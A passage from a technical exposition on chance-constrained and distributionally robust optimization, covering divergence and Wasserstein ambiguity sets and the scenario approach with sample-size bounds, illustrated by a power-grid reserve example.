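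Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here α is ε minus the radius of the set, so a radius of 0.05 uses up the operator's entire 5%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the true distribution. If d is the largest divergence allowed, α is the value below ε that solves

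ε ln(ε/α) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − α)) = d.

Shifting the whole normal distribution by 45 MW produces a divergence of d = 0.1. With this divergence and ε = 5%, α is 0.27% and the reserve is 278 MW. At ε = 1%, α falls to about 1.7 in ten million and the reserve rises to 510 MW.

Heinlein and colleagues also list formulas for the Hellinger and χ² distances. There is no such direct rule for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Where the rule exists, it applies to any event, including "at least one zone runs short", so it also covers joint constraints. But the planner must still solve the original problem at a stricter risk level, and Hanasusanto and colleagues note that even checking whether a given decision is safe can remain intractable.

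To compare the distances, Heinlein and colleagues took 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they found the nominal distribution and the smallest radius that covered all 25. At ε = 1%, the perturbed risk level was 0.49% with the likelihood-ratio cap and 0.03% with the χ² distance. It was zero in their table with the Kullback–Leibler, Hellinger and total variation distances.

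These figures somewhat overstate the cap's advantage because each distance had its own nominal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2.03 for the cap and 1.75 for χ². The levels that a decision has to withstand are about 5.4 for the cap and 6.1 for χ², so the cap still has an advantage, but a smaller one.

The cap suits very small risk levels because it reduces every ε by the same factor. At a risk level of one in a million with a normal nominal distribution, a cap of 2 raises the reserve only from 475 to 489 MW. At the same risk level, the Kullback–Leibler set with d = 0.1 would require roughly 45,000 MW, and the moments-only set 100,000 MW.

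That low price depends on a strong assumption about the tail. If the true imbalance is normal with a standard deviation of 101 MW instead of 100, the ratio of its density to the nominal density grows without limit in the tails, so no cap on the ratio covers it. Heinlein and colleagues acknowledge that the nominal distribution must have the longest tail, but say the planner can choose it accordingly. To know that the tail she chooses is long enough for a one-in-a-million guarantee, she needs information about events she has almost certainly never observed.

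### Are the sets too conservative, or arbitrary?

Critics of moment sets can object that the worst-case two-point distribution is unrealistic. No grid has an imbalance that is always either 436 or −23 MW, yet an operator who plans for that distribution buys 271 MW more than a normal distribution requires. Mercadier and Strobel's data show that real distributions can be far from the worst case. They compared the 1% quantile of daily stock losses, over rolling windows of 60 and 260 days, with the single-peak limit of 6.59 standard deviations. The quantile never exceeded the limit in more than 21 million comparisons, which they take as evidence that the limit is reliable and conservative.

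The comparison is better evidence of conservatism than of reliability. The quantile and the standard deviation came from the same window, and by Cantelli's inequality, any window's 1% quantile lies within about 10 standard deviations of its mean. The comparison therefore could not reveal a loss that nothing in the preceding window indicated, which is what a risk manager most needs to know about.

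One reply to the critics is that planners should add what they know until the worst case looks plausible. An upper limit on the imbalance helps most at small risk levels. If engineers can show that the imbalance never exceeds 500 MW, the reserve at 5% is still 436 MW, but for any ε below 3.8% it is 500 MW. At 1%, the table gives 995 MW without this limit. Below 3.8%, knowing the mean and standard deviation doesn't reduce the reserve any further, and the probabilistic guarantee requires as much reserve as a guarantee that always holds.

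There is also a case for keeping some of the conservatism. Suppose a failure produces an imbalance of 4,000 MW once in 10,000 hours on average. It would raise the standard deviation only from 100 to 108 MW, and an operator with one year of hourly records would have a 42% chance of never having seen it. A normal distribution fitted to a record without the failure would give a reserve of 372 MW at a risk level of one in 10,000. The moments-only reserve of about 10,000 MW would cover the failure, though few operators could afford it. At a risk level of 5%, the failure is rare enough to ignore, and the extra 271 MW that the moments-only set requires mainly protects against misjudging the distribution's shape in its ordinary range. The moments-only set therefore seems a sensible default at risk levels of a few percent when data are scarce, and close to useless at one in a million.

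Divergence sets are harder to defend against the charge of arbitrariness. An engineer can say what a 500 MW limit means, but hardly anyone can say whether a Kullback–Leibler radius should be 0.1 or 0.2. At ε = 1%, going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the reserve from 510 to about 680 MW. The same difficulty would arise for an AI system whose world model returned a set of distributions. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report that theoretical guidance on such parameters tends to be too conservative, so practitioners choose them by cross-validation and tests on fresh data. If the reserve is exactly large enough, that works at a 5% risk level, where a year of hourly records should contain about 438 shortfalls, but not at one in a million, where the first shortfall would take 114 years on average to appear.

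## Ambiguity sets built around data: the Wasserstein ball

An operator with a record of past imbalances may want to centre the ambiguity set on that record. If the set is defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it contains only distributions that put all their probability on values already in the record. If the true imbalance varies continuously, its distribution therefore lies outside the set, however large the radius. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so the set can include distributions with values not in the record.

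### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest cost of turning one into the other, when moving a probability p over m megawatts costs p × m. Formally,

d_W(P, Q) = min E‖ξ − ξ′‖,

where the minimum runs over all joint distributions in which ξ follows P and ξ′ follows Q. Each joint distribution is a plan for which probability goes where.

Suppose the record consists of three imbalances, −60, 0 and 90 MW, each with probability 1/3. A second distribution gives probability 1/3 to each of −60, 30 and 150 MW. One plan leaves −60 in place, moves 0 to 30 and moves 90 to 150, for an average move of (0 + 30 + 60)/3 = 30 MW. Another also leaves −60 in place but moves 0 to 150 and 90 to 30, for an average move of (0 + 150 + 60)/3 = 70 MW. No plan can have an average move below 30 MW, because every plan must raise the mean by 30 MW. The distance between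 the two distributions is therefore 30 MW.

The distance is in megawatts, so an engineer can interpret it more easily than a divergence. For example, if meter readings are wrong by up to 5 MW, the recorded distribution lies within 5 MW of the one accurate meters would have recorded.

### The worst distribution in the ball

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn start with the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N observations a probability of 1/N. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance θ of the empirical one. The planner then chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution in the ball.

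This looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but duality reduces it to a manageable problem. For a loss ℓ(ξ), the worst-case average over the ball equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λθ + (1/N) Σᵢ max over ξ of [ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖] }.

Here λ is the penalty per megawatt of movement. Each observation ξᵢ moves to wherever the loss, minus λ times the distance it moves, is largest, and λ adjusts until the total movement fits the limit θ. If the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, the expression becomes a finite convex program. For many common losses it is a linear program if the planner measures distance by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest absolute change.

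If the loss is convex with a steepest slope of κ per megawatt, and the imbalance can take any value, the worst-case average loss is the sample average plus κθ. The worst-case average shortfall, for instance, rises by 1 MW for each megawatt of radius. The CVaR formula divides shortfalls by ε, so its steepest slope is 1/ε and the ball adds θ/ε to the CVaR of the record. At a 5% risk level, a radius of 1 MW adds 20 MW.

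### How large the ball must be

If the ball contains the true distribution, any bound that holds throughout the ball holds for the truth. The operator therefore needs a radius large enough for this to happen with probability at least 1 − β. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take one from a theorem by Fournier and Guillin. When the uncertain quantity has d components, with d at least 3, and the record is long enough, the radius is

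θ = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/d).

For d = 1 the exponent is 1/2, and for d = 2 the formula is slightly more complicated.

With this radius, every decision that satisfies the robust chance constraint has a true violation probability of at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. The guarantee covers all decisions and all constraints at once, so the operator can choose the reserve after studying the data.

The theorem assumes that observations are i.i.d. and that the true distribution has light tails, meaning that the average of exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ) is finite for some a greater than 1. Bounded and normal distributions meet this condition, but an exponential distribution's tail is too heavy. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on a, on that average and on d, so the operator needs a limit on how heavy the tail is to compute the radius. Her record cannot supply this limit. Although she used data to avoid assuming a distribution,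 she still has to make an assumption about its tail, where she has the fewest observations.

The exponent 1/d makes the radius shrink very slowly when there are many uncertain quantities. Halving it requires 2ᵈ times as much data once d is at least 3. For the ten-zone grid, an operator with one year of records would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 years of records to halve the radius, compared with four years for a single zone. The radius shrinks so slowly because a continuous distribution spreads its probability between the observations, and in ten dimensions even the observation nearest to a given point is usually far away. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) calls this curse of dimensionality "fundamental", since no sharper analysis could make a ball that must contain the true distribution shrink at an essentially faster rate.

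### The distance from each observation to a shortfall

A chance constraint limits a probability rather than an average cost, but the worst distribution is still easy to construct. In the three-point record, suppose the operator holds 150 MW of reserve, and count an imbalance that reaches the reserve as a shortfall. The observations are 60, 150 and 210 MW away from a shortfall. The worst distribution moves probability from the nearest observation first, from 90 MW up to 150 MW. The radius limits the probability moved times the distance, so a radius of 10 MW allows 10/60 = 1/6 to move, and the worst-case violation probability is 17%. With a radius of 30 MW, moving the entire third from 90 MW uses 20 MW, and the remaining 10 MW moves another 10/150 = 1/15 from the observation at zero, which raises the worst case to 40%.

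Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, turned this procedure into an exact test. Sort the observations by their distance to the unsafe set, nearest first. For any positive radius, a decision satisfies the robust chance constraint exactly when

(1/N) × (sum of the εN smallest distances) ≥ θ.

The left-hand side is the Wasserstein distance needed to make a share ε of the record unsafe. If it is at least θ, no distribution in the ball can violate the constraint with probability greater than ε. Observations that are already unsafe have distance zero, so they add nothing to the sum.

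The table applies this test to a long record that matches a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 MW.

| Radius θ | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the record itself) | 164.5 MW | 232.6 MW | 309 MW |
| 1 MW | 215 MW | 366 MW | 1,337 MW |
| 5 MW | 306 MW | 767 MW | 5,337 MW |

Even a small radius greatly increases the required reserve at strict risk levels, because the worst distribution concentrates the whole allowed shift in a tiny share of the hours. When ε is below 1/N, the required reserve is the largest observation plus θ/ε. At a risk level of one in a million, a radius of 1 MW therefore adds a million megawatts, ten times what the moments-only set requires. Only a physical limit on the imbalance would make the ball usable at that level.

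For problems with many decisions, Chen and colleagues write the test as a mixed-integer program. The distance from an observation to a violation of one linear constraint is the remaining margin divided by a measure of how strongly the uncertain quantities affect that constraint. When several constraints must hold jointly, the distance is the smallest of these. If the zones of the ten-zone grid cannot share reserve, the distance for each past hour is the spare reserve in the zone closest to running short. The exact version for joint constraints requires that the random quantities don't multiply the decision.

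The program has one yes-or-no variable per observation, as many as the ordinary sample approximation. For a single constraint, robustness adds only N + 1 continuous variables and N constraints. Chen and colleagues note that Xie independently derived similar formulations in 2018, and that their own needs fewer yes-or-no variables for joint constraints. Both the ordinary and robust versions are NP-hard.

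Planners can avoid the integer variables by using worst-case CVaR or, for joint constraints, the union bound. Chen and colleagues found that either can give a much worse decision than the exact program, and that neither is consistently better than the other. In the reserve example, CVaR requires modestly more reserve. At a 5% risk level and a radius of 1 MW, it requires 226 MW, compared with 215 MW for the exact program. At a radius of 5 MW, the difference is less than 1 MW. The reserve then exceeds nearly every recorded imbalance, and once it exceeds the largest, the CVaR and exact conditions are the same.

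Two recent papers extend the exact formulation. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (Bomze, De Vicente and Küçükyavuz, 2026) applies it to problems where the uncertain loss is quadratic in the decision, such as portfolio choice. It shows that the reformulation stays exact and tractable when the distance between two data matrices is measured by their largest entrywise difference. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs* (2026) covers constraints that must hold under particular conditions, such as a forecast of strong wind. The planner then needs a second guarantee from the data, a lower limit on how often those conditions occur. The two guarantees have separate failure probabilities, which add up to the overall β.

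### Guarantees without the dimension penalty

A ball can give a valid bound without containing the true distribution. Suppose the operator has 8,760 hourly imbalances that are independent draws from the normal distribution. The record lies about 1.4 MW from the true distribution on average, and a radius of 1.4 MW leads to a reserve of about 225 MW at the 5% level. She could instead set the reserve equal to the 390th largest imbalance, which is only about 170 MW. By the same binomial reasoning as in the 90-observation example, this gives 99% confidence that the violation probability is at most 5%.

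A ball with a radius of 0.015 MW would give the same 170 MW reserve. Such a ball almost certainly excludes the true distribution, yet the bound for this constraint holds with 99% confidence. The larger radius protects every decision and constraint the operator could consider, including many she never will. The Wasserstein ball therefore seems a poor choice for setting a single reserve. It is more useful when there are many decisions and no simple count is available, but the dimension penalty is also most severe in those problems.

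Several later results reduce the penalty by placing a weaker requirement on the ball. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) describes work by Blanchet and colleagues in which the ball only has to contain some distribution that shares an optimal decision with the true one. A radius proportional to 1/√N is then enough, so halving the radius takes four times the data in any dimension. However, this result is asymptotic, holding as the record grows without limit while the dimension stays fixed, and an operator with a finite record cannot tell how close she is to that limit. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved a finite-sample version, up to logarithmic factors, for problems with a linear structure such as regression and classification.

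Gao extended the finite-sample result to much more general losses. With a radius of about 1/√N, the worst-case average over the ball bounds the true average for all decisions at once, up to an error of order 1/N. Depending on the version of the distance, either the loss or its gradient must change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the data. The true distribution must also satisfy conditions that keep sample averages close to true averages.

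A chance constraint meets neither condition on the loss, because the quantity it averages jumps from 0 to 1 when the imbalance exceeds the reserve. The operator could apply the theorem to the CVaR substitute, which has no jump, but its slope of 1/ε would enter the bound and make the margin grow in proportion to 1/ε. The theorem therefore avoids the dimension penalty for average losses, but only partly for the probability of a rare violation.

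### Choosing the radius by theorem or by testing

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the radius from their guarantee in practice. The constants in the theorem are larger than necessary, the bound may hold even when the true distribution lies outside the ball, and the formula depends on the data only through the number of observations. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping instead. Cross-validation solves the problem on part of the data for many candidate radii and keeps the one that performs best on the rest. Bootstrapping resamples the data many times and looks for the smallest radius whose bound holds in the desired share of the resamples.

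They tested these methods on a simulated market with ten assets and normally distributed returns, where they could calculate each portfolio's true performance. The investor minimized a weighted sum of the average loss and the CVaR in the worst 20% of cases. They simulated 200 records of each length. As the radius grew, true performance improved, peaked near the radius at which the bound held in nearly every simulation, and then deteriorated. Moderate robustness therefore improved both the portfolios and the bound. Portfolios with a tuned radius also tended to outperform those based only on the sample average.

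The tuned radii shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, while the theorem gives a rate of N^(−1/10) in ten dimensions. Increasing the sample from 30 to 3,000 observations therefore divides the tuned radius by about 10, but the theorem's radius by only 1.6. This is good evidence that the theorem is far too conservative for problems like this one, with light-tailed data and a continuous loss. It doesn't show that a tuned radius would be adequate for a rare-event constraint on heavy-tailed data.

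The proof also does not cover a tuned radius. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) states that the high-probability guarantee does not follow when the planner selects the radius heuristically. In the portfolio experiment, tuning for the best performance could make the bound less reliable. Bootstrapping for a reliability of 90% or 75% gave bounds that held noticeably more often than targeted. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn could only suggest that overlap between the bootstrap records might be the cause. Without an explanation, nobody can be sure that the error will also be on the safe side in the next application.

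Authors often prove a guarantee with one radius and run their experiments with another. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) derives a radius that contains the true distribution with a stated probability, but notes that this radius may be overly conservative and treats the radii as parameters to tune offline. The theorem doesn't cover a controller that uses a radius smaller than the derived one, so readers of such papers need to know which radius produced the reported performance.

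The 2026 paper on conformal prediction suggests a compromise for choosing the starting radius. Conformal prediction allows for the finite sample by setting a limit at a slightly higher quantile of the record than the target, much as the operator did when she chose the 390th largest imbalance instead of the 438th. The paper converts this correction into a radius that a planner can use as a reference, but warns that it is not generally certified, because the correction controls one quantile and doesn't ensure that the ball contains the true distribution.

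An operator who tunes the radius can still prove a bound by testing the resulting decision on fresh data, as with sample average approximation. The ball is then used only to find a good candidate. The test requires no assumption about tails or dimension, but it does require independent observations. Neighbouring hours on a grid resemble each other, so a year of hourly records contains fewer than 8,760 independent observations, and a bound that treats every hour as independent will overstate the operator's confidence.

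## The scenario approach and its sample-size bounds

An operator who sets the reserve equal to the largest of 90 past imbalances is already using the scenario approach in its simplest form. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, introduced the general method, which works the same way for any number of decisions. The planner collects N i.i.d. scenarios, imposes the constraint for every one of them, and looks for the cheapest decision that satisfies them all:

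minimize the cost of x, subject to g(x, ξᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

This problem contains no probabilities. If g is convex in x, an ordinary convex solver can handle it without the integer variables of sample average approximation or the radius of a Wasserstein ball. The planner only has to choose N, the number of scenarios. With too few, the decision is likely to be unsafe, and with too many, it costs more than necessary. The scenarios can be past observations or draws from a model.

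### Support constraints

With a single reserve, the sampled scenario with the largest imbalance determines the solution. With more variables, several scenarios may determine it together. A support constraint is a scenario whose removal would change the solution.

Imagine a problem with two variables, where each scenario rules out everything on one side of a straight line and the cost of a decision is its height. The solution is the lowest point that no scenario rules out, and here it lies at the bottom of a V formed by two lines. Both lines are support constraints because removing either would lower the solution, while removing a line that doesn't pass through that point would change nothing. If a third line passed through the same point, at least one of the three could be removed without moving the solution. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*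 (2019) notes that in a convex problem every support constraint is active, meaning that the solution lies on its boundary, but an active constraint need not be a support constraint.

A convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints. This follows from Helly's theorem, by which a finite collection of convex sets in the plane has a common point if every three of the sets do. Suppose a two-variable problem had three support constraints. Removing any one of them would allow a decision with a lower objective value that satisfies all the other scenarios. For each support constraint, let one set contain the decisions that satisfy it and all the non-support scenarios. Let a fourth set contain every decision with a lower objective value than the optimum. These four sets are convex and any three of them share a point, so by Helly's theorem all four do. That point would satisfy every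 scenario with a lower objective value than the optimum, which is impossible. In d dimensions, Helly's theorem requires every d + 1 sets to share a point, and the same argument rules out d + 1 support constraints.

In the ten-zone grid, where the zones cannot share reserve, the cheapest solution gives each zone reserve equal to its largest sampled imbalance. The support constraints come from the hours in which at least one zone had its largest imbalance, so there are at most ten.

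### The theorem and why it holds

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for every convex problem with d variables, and for every distribution,

Pᴺ(V(x_N) > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. If the planner chooses N so that this sum is at most β, she has confidence 1 − β that the violation probability is at most ε.

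Their proof begins with fully supported problems, which have exactly d support constraints with probability 1. Suppose the planner solves such a problem with only d scenarios, and let α be the violation probability of the result. She then draws another N − d scenarios. All of them satisfy the existing solution with probability (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ, and in that case the first d scenarios are also the support constraints of the full problem. Any other group of d scenarios is equally likely to be the one that determines the solution, and exactly one group does. The probabilities for the C(N, d) groups therefore add up to 1:

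C(N, d) × E[(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ] = 1 for every N ≥ d.

The only distribution of α that satisfies all these equations is P(α ≤ a) = aᵈ. For a single reserve and a continuous imbalance, this means that if the operator sets the reserve equal to one past imbalance, the violation probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. To find the probability that N scenarios lead to a violation probability above ε, Campi and Garatti include only values of α above ε in the average, then integrate by parts to get the binomial sum.

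The bound is therefore exact for fully supported problems, so no better bound can hold for all convex problems. For problems that are not fully supported, Campi and Garatti enlarge the solution into a ball that touches d constraints, and show that having fewer support constraints can only make the decision safer.

They illustrate the theorem with 1,650 random points in the plane and the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. The strip has three variables (its slope, height and half-width), and it contains at least 99% of the distribution with confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵. That confidence is exact because the problem is fully supported. The smallest circle around the points also has three variables, but two points at opposite ends of a diameter can determine it, so the same confidence is conservative for the circle. An earlier bound on the probability of containing less than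 99% of the distribution gives 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### Sample sizes for the reserve

With d = 1 the sum has a single term, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶ the operator needs 270 scenarios. Geng and Xie also give a formula that needs no numerical search,

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

which is safe but asks for more. The table compares the two for the same ε and β.

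| Decision variables | Binomial bound | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 593 |
| 10 | 643 | 953 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | 40,553 |

In this bound, d is the number of decision variables, whereas the radius of a Wasserstein ball depends on the number of uncertain quantities. An operator who holds one central reserve against the combined errors of 1,000 wind farms therefore still needs only 270 scenarios. But if she sets a separate reserve for each of 1,000 zones, she needs more than two and a half years of hourly records, even if the hours are independent of each other.

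The number of scenarios is also roughly proportional to 1/ε. For ten variables and β = 10⁻⁵, Campi and Garatti calculate 581 scenarios at a 5% risk level, 2,942 at 1% and 29,513 at 0.1%, so the method becomes impractical for very rare harms.

The operator would need the same number of scenarios, 270, to test a single reserve she had fixed before seeing any data. If the true violation probability were above ε, she would find no shortfall in N fresh imbalances with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. After 270 hours without a shortfall, she can therefore claim a violation probability of at most 5%, at β = 10⁻⁶. Choosing a single reserve from the data takes no more scenarios than testing a fixed one, but choosing a plan with ten variables takes 373 more than testing a fixed plan.

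However, a fixed plan can fail the test even when it meets the limit. A reserve that falls short in 1% of hours is well within the 5% limit, but it has a 93% chance of at least one shortfall in 270 hours. The scenario approach avoids this problem by choosing a decision that satisfies the constraint in every scenario.

### Discarding the worst scenarios

Covering every scenario makes the reserve depend on the extremes of the sample. If imbalances are normally distributed, the largest of 270 has a median of about 280 MW, which is 115 MW more than the 164.5 MW that the chance constraint requires. In a typical sample, the true violation probability is only about 0.26%, far below the limit the operator set.

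Collecting more data makes this worse. The largest of 8,760 imbalances has a median of about 378 MW. If the record includes the rare 4,000 MW failure from the earlier example, the basic scenario approach requires a reserve of 4,000 MW, although a 5% limit would allow the operator to ignore that failure.

Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, let the planner remove k scenarios before solving. Their guarantee holds if

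C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, k + d − 1.

With a single reserve, the factor in front equals 1. An operator with 643 scenarios can discard the nine largest imbalances and set the reserve at the tenth largest, typically about 217 MW. With 8,760 independent scenarios, the operator can discard about 340, which lowers the reserve to about 176 MW at the same ε and β. With discarding, more data brings the reserve closer to the 164.5 MW optimum.

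The planner may use any rule to choose which k scenarios to discard, provided that the final solution violates all of them. The integer program from sample average approximation would find the best choice, but a greedy method that removes one scenario at a time has the same guarantee and is much faster. The factor C(k + d − 1, k) accounts for this freedom, and it can make the bound much more conservative. With ten zones and 8,760 scenarios, the operator may discard about 240. Campi and Garatti also prove a limit on how much the bound can be improved. In this case, no guarantee that covers every convex problem and every removal rule could allow more than about 330. Cannon (2017) obtains tighter bounds by selecting the scenarios at random, which gives the planner less control over which ones are discarded.

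In their main example, Campi and Garatti fit a cubic curve to 2,000 random points and look for the narrowest strip around the curve that contains every point. They then remove points greedily. The first ten removals reduce the width from 6.08 to 4.32, while the bound on the probability that a new point falls outside rises from 1.7% to 3.1%. After 90 removals the width is 2.06 and the bound is 9.7%. They computed ten strips in all and gave each a β of 10⁻¹⁰, so all ten bounds hold together with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, and an analyst can compare them before choosing one. This comparison seems the most useful feature of the method in practice, since few planners know exactly how much risk they want to take before they have seen how much performance they must give up to reduce it.

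### Counting support constraints after solving

The sample-size bound allows for as many support constraints as variables, but there are often fewer. If one weather front affects all ten zones, the same hour may set the record in every zone, and one scenario then determines all ten reserves.

Geng and Xie describe a "wait-and-judge" theorem, which Campi and Garatti published in 2016, that takes advantage of this. The planner solves the problem, counts the support constraints, and only then calculates the bound. If she finds k of them, the violation probability is at most ε(k) = 1 − t with confidence 1 − β, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

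(β/(N + 1)) × Σ C(m, k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over m = k, …, N.

For the ten-zone grid with 643 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives a bound of 5.9% if the operator finds ten support constraints, 4.5% if she finds five, and 3.0% if she finds one. A bound based on the number she finds is looser than one based on the same number known in advance as a maximum. With ten support constraints, she could have claimed 5% without counting, and if she had known in advance that there could never be more than one, she could have claimed 2.1%.

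Geng and Xie recommend this approach when data are scarce, as in medical experiments, where the planner cannot obtain the required number of scenarios on demand. If the bound is too high and she can collect more data, she can try again, but she must divide β among the attempts.

Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, show how conservative the usual bound can be. In their example, 30 decision variables must lie within a sphere whose radius is random, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The smallest sampled sphere is always the only support constraint. For ε = 5% and β = 0.1%, the exact answer is a radius of 1.35. The usual bound requires 923 scenarios, and the smallest radius among them averages −0.21, so typically no decision satisfies them all. Discarding five scenarios out of 1,535 gives an average radius of 0.31. Their method counts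 the support constraints and then uses the spare risk to discard scenarios, which raises the average to 0.49, still far below 1.35.

A planner can sometimes prove in advance that there will be few support constraints. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) shows that a chance constraint needs fewer scenarios if it leaves some directions of the decision free, and that a problem can include several chance constraints, each with its own risk level. If the operator accepts a separate 5% limit in each zone, every constraint involves only one reserve. If she also splits β equally among the ten constraints, she needs 315 scenarios instead of 643, but she loses the joint guarantee.

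*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) develops bounds for many such requirements at once. In its numerical study, with 1,000 scenarios, 100 support scenarios in total and β = 10⁻⁵, the bound for a single criterion is 15.8%. As the number of criteria rises to 250, one of the bounds approaches a limit that does not depend on that number, and it is very close to the limit beyond about 50 criteria.

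### Problems that are not convex

Without convexity, the number of support constraints can exceed the number of variables. Suppose the operator wants to start a short repair as early as possible, and each scenario rules out an interval when the line is busy. Three scenarios block hours 0 to 2, 1.5 to 4, and 3.5 to 6, so the earliest start is hour 6. Removing any one of the three would allow an earlier start, so all three are support constraints, even though the problem has only one variable. Extending the chain of overlapping intervals with more scenarios can make the number of support constraints arbitrarily large.

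*Beyond Chance-Constrained Convex Mixed-Integer Optimization* (De Loera, La Haye and colleagues, 2015) generalized Calafiore and Campi's algorithm beyond convex problems that mix whole-number and continuous variables. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) went further, treating any procedure that turns observations into a decision. Their theory replaces d with the solution's complexity, which now means the size of the smallest group of scenarios that would lead to the same decision on its own.

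A simple version of the bound follows from the union bound. Take a group of k scenarios and the decision it determines. If that decision has a violation probability above ε, the other N − k scenarios all satisfy it with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. There are C(N, k) such groups, and k can take N different values below N, so it is enough to choose ε for each k such that

C(N, k) (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = β/N.

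With 643 scenarios, a complexity of ten and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound on the violation probability is 10.4%, while the wait-and-judge theorem for convex problems gives 5.9%. This argument requires only that the k scenarios alone would have led to the same decision, so the solver doesn't have to find the best one.

Finding the complexity can be harder than solving the original problem. In the repair example, a start at hour 6 touches only the last of the three blocked intervals, so a planner who counted active constraints would get a complexity of one instead of three. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that the planner may have to remove scenarios one at a time, solving the problem again after each removal, and that finding the smallest group may be a very hard combinatorial problem. She can stop early, because a larger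 group still gives a valid but weaker bound. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for convex problems, uses the same notion of complexity to calculate a risk bound without additional samples.

### Repeated problems and many variables

A planner who repeatedly solves similar problems can estimate the complexity from earlier solutions instead of computing it, as Berger and Jungers (2025) do in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*. In a fully supported problem, the violation probability follows a Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1. Their method replaces d with an unknown θ, fits θ to the sample sizes and violation probabilities of past solutions, and uses the fitted value to choose the next N.

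One of their examples plans a path around two moving obstacles using 100 intermediate points in the plane, which gives 200 decision variables. The convex theorem would not apply to this problem, and even in a convex problem with 200 variables, their 20 sampled obstacle positions would have given no guarantee. They ran the experiment 1,000 times and fitted the Beta curve to the resulting violation probabilities.

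Berger and Jungers prove that their method converges to the right sample size when the complexity is fixed, and they test it on problems where the complexity or the distribution changes. But the method needs the violation probability of every past solution, and if the planner has to estimate this by sampling, they do not count the extra samples. The method therefore mainly saves computing time, which matters most for non-convex problems that become much harder with every added scenario.

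For problems with many variables, Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, derives a bound that doesn't explicitly depend on d. The planner asks each scenario constraint to hold with a margin γ, so that g(x, ξᵢ) ≤ −γ. If all of them do, then with confidence 1 − β,

V(x) ≤ (2/γ) R_N + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

Here R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available constraint functions can match random signs attached to the scenarios. The bound holds for every decision at once, even if the problem is nonconvex and the solver has not found the optimum.

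The second term alone requires 2,764 scenarios for ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶. With that many scenarios, Campi and Garatti's theorem covers more than 80 variables in a convex problem, so in this basic form the margin bound is only worth considering for larger or non-convex problems. Its second term also shrinks as 1/√N, so reducing ε by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many scenarios instead of ten times. The number of variables can still matter indirectly, because R_N usually grows with the size of the decisions and of the uncertain coefficients. If adding zones makes those larger relative to the margin, the planner still needs more data.

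### Infeasible samples and dependent data

Campi and Garatti's theorem assumes that for every finite set of scenarios, some decision satisfies them all. This can fail for a real operator, who cannot buy unlimited reserve. If she has only 300 MW available and imbalances are normally distributed, there is a 31% chance that at least one of 270 scenarios exceeds 300 MW. The scenario problem then has no solution, although 164.5 MW would have met the chance constraint. She can discard scenarios, or she can allow violations at a penalty, as Lauer does with a "soft" margin that permits some constraints to miss the target.

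All of these bounds hold for any distribution, but they require i.i.d. scenarios. Neighbouring hours resemble each other, and one remedy is to make each scenario a longer stretch of time. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* describes control methods in which a scenario is a whole sequence of disturbances over the planning horizon. If the grid operator treats each day as one scenario, the constraint becomes that no zone runs short at any hour of the day. For ten zones and β = 10⁻⁶, a year's 365 scenarios support a limit of 8.7% of days with a shortage, rather than 5%. Consecutive days can also share the same weather, so even this figure may be too optimistic.

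## Guarantees over a sequence of decisions

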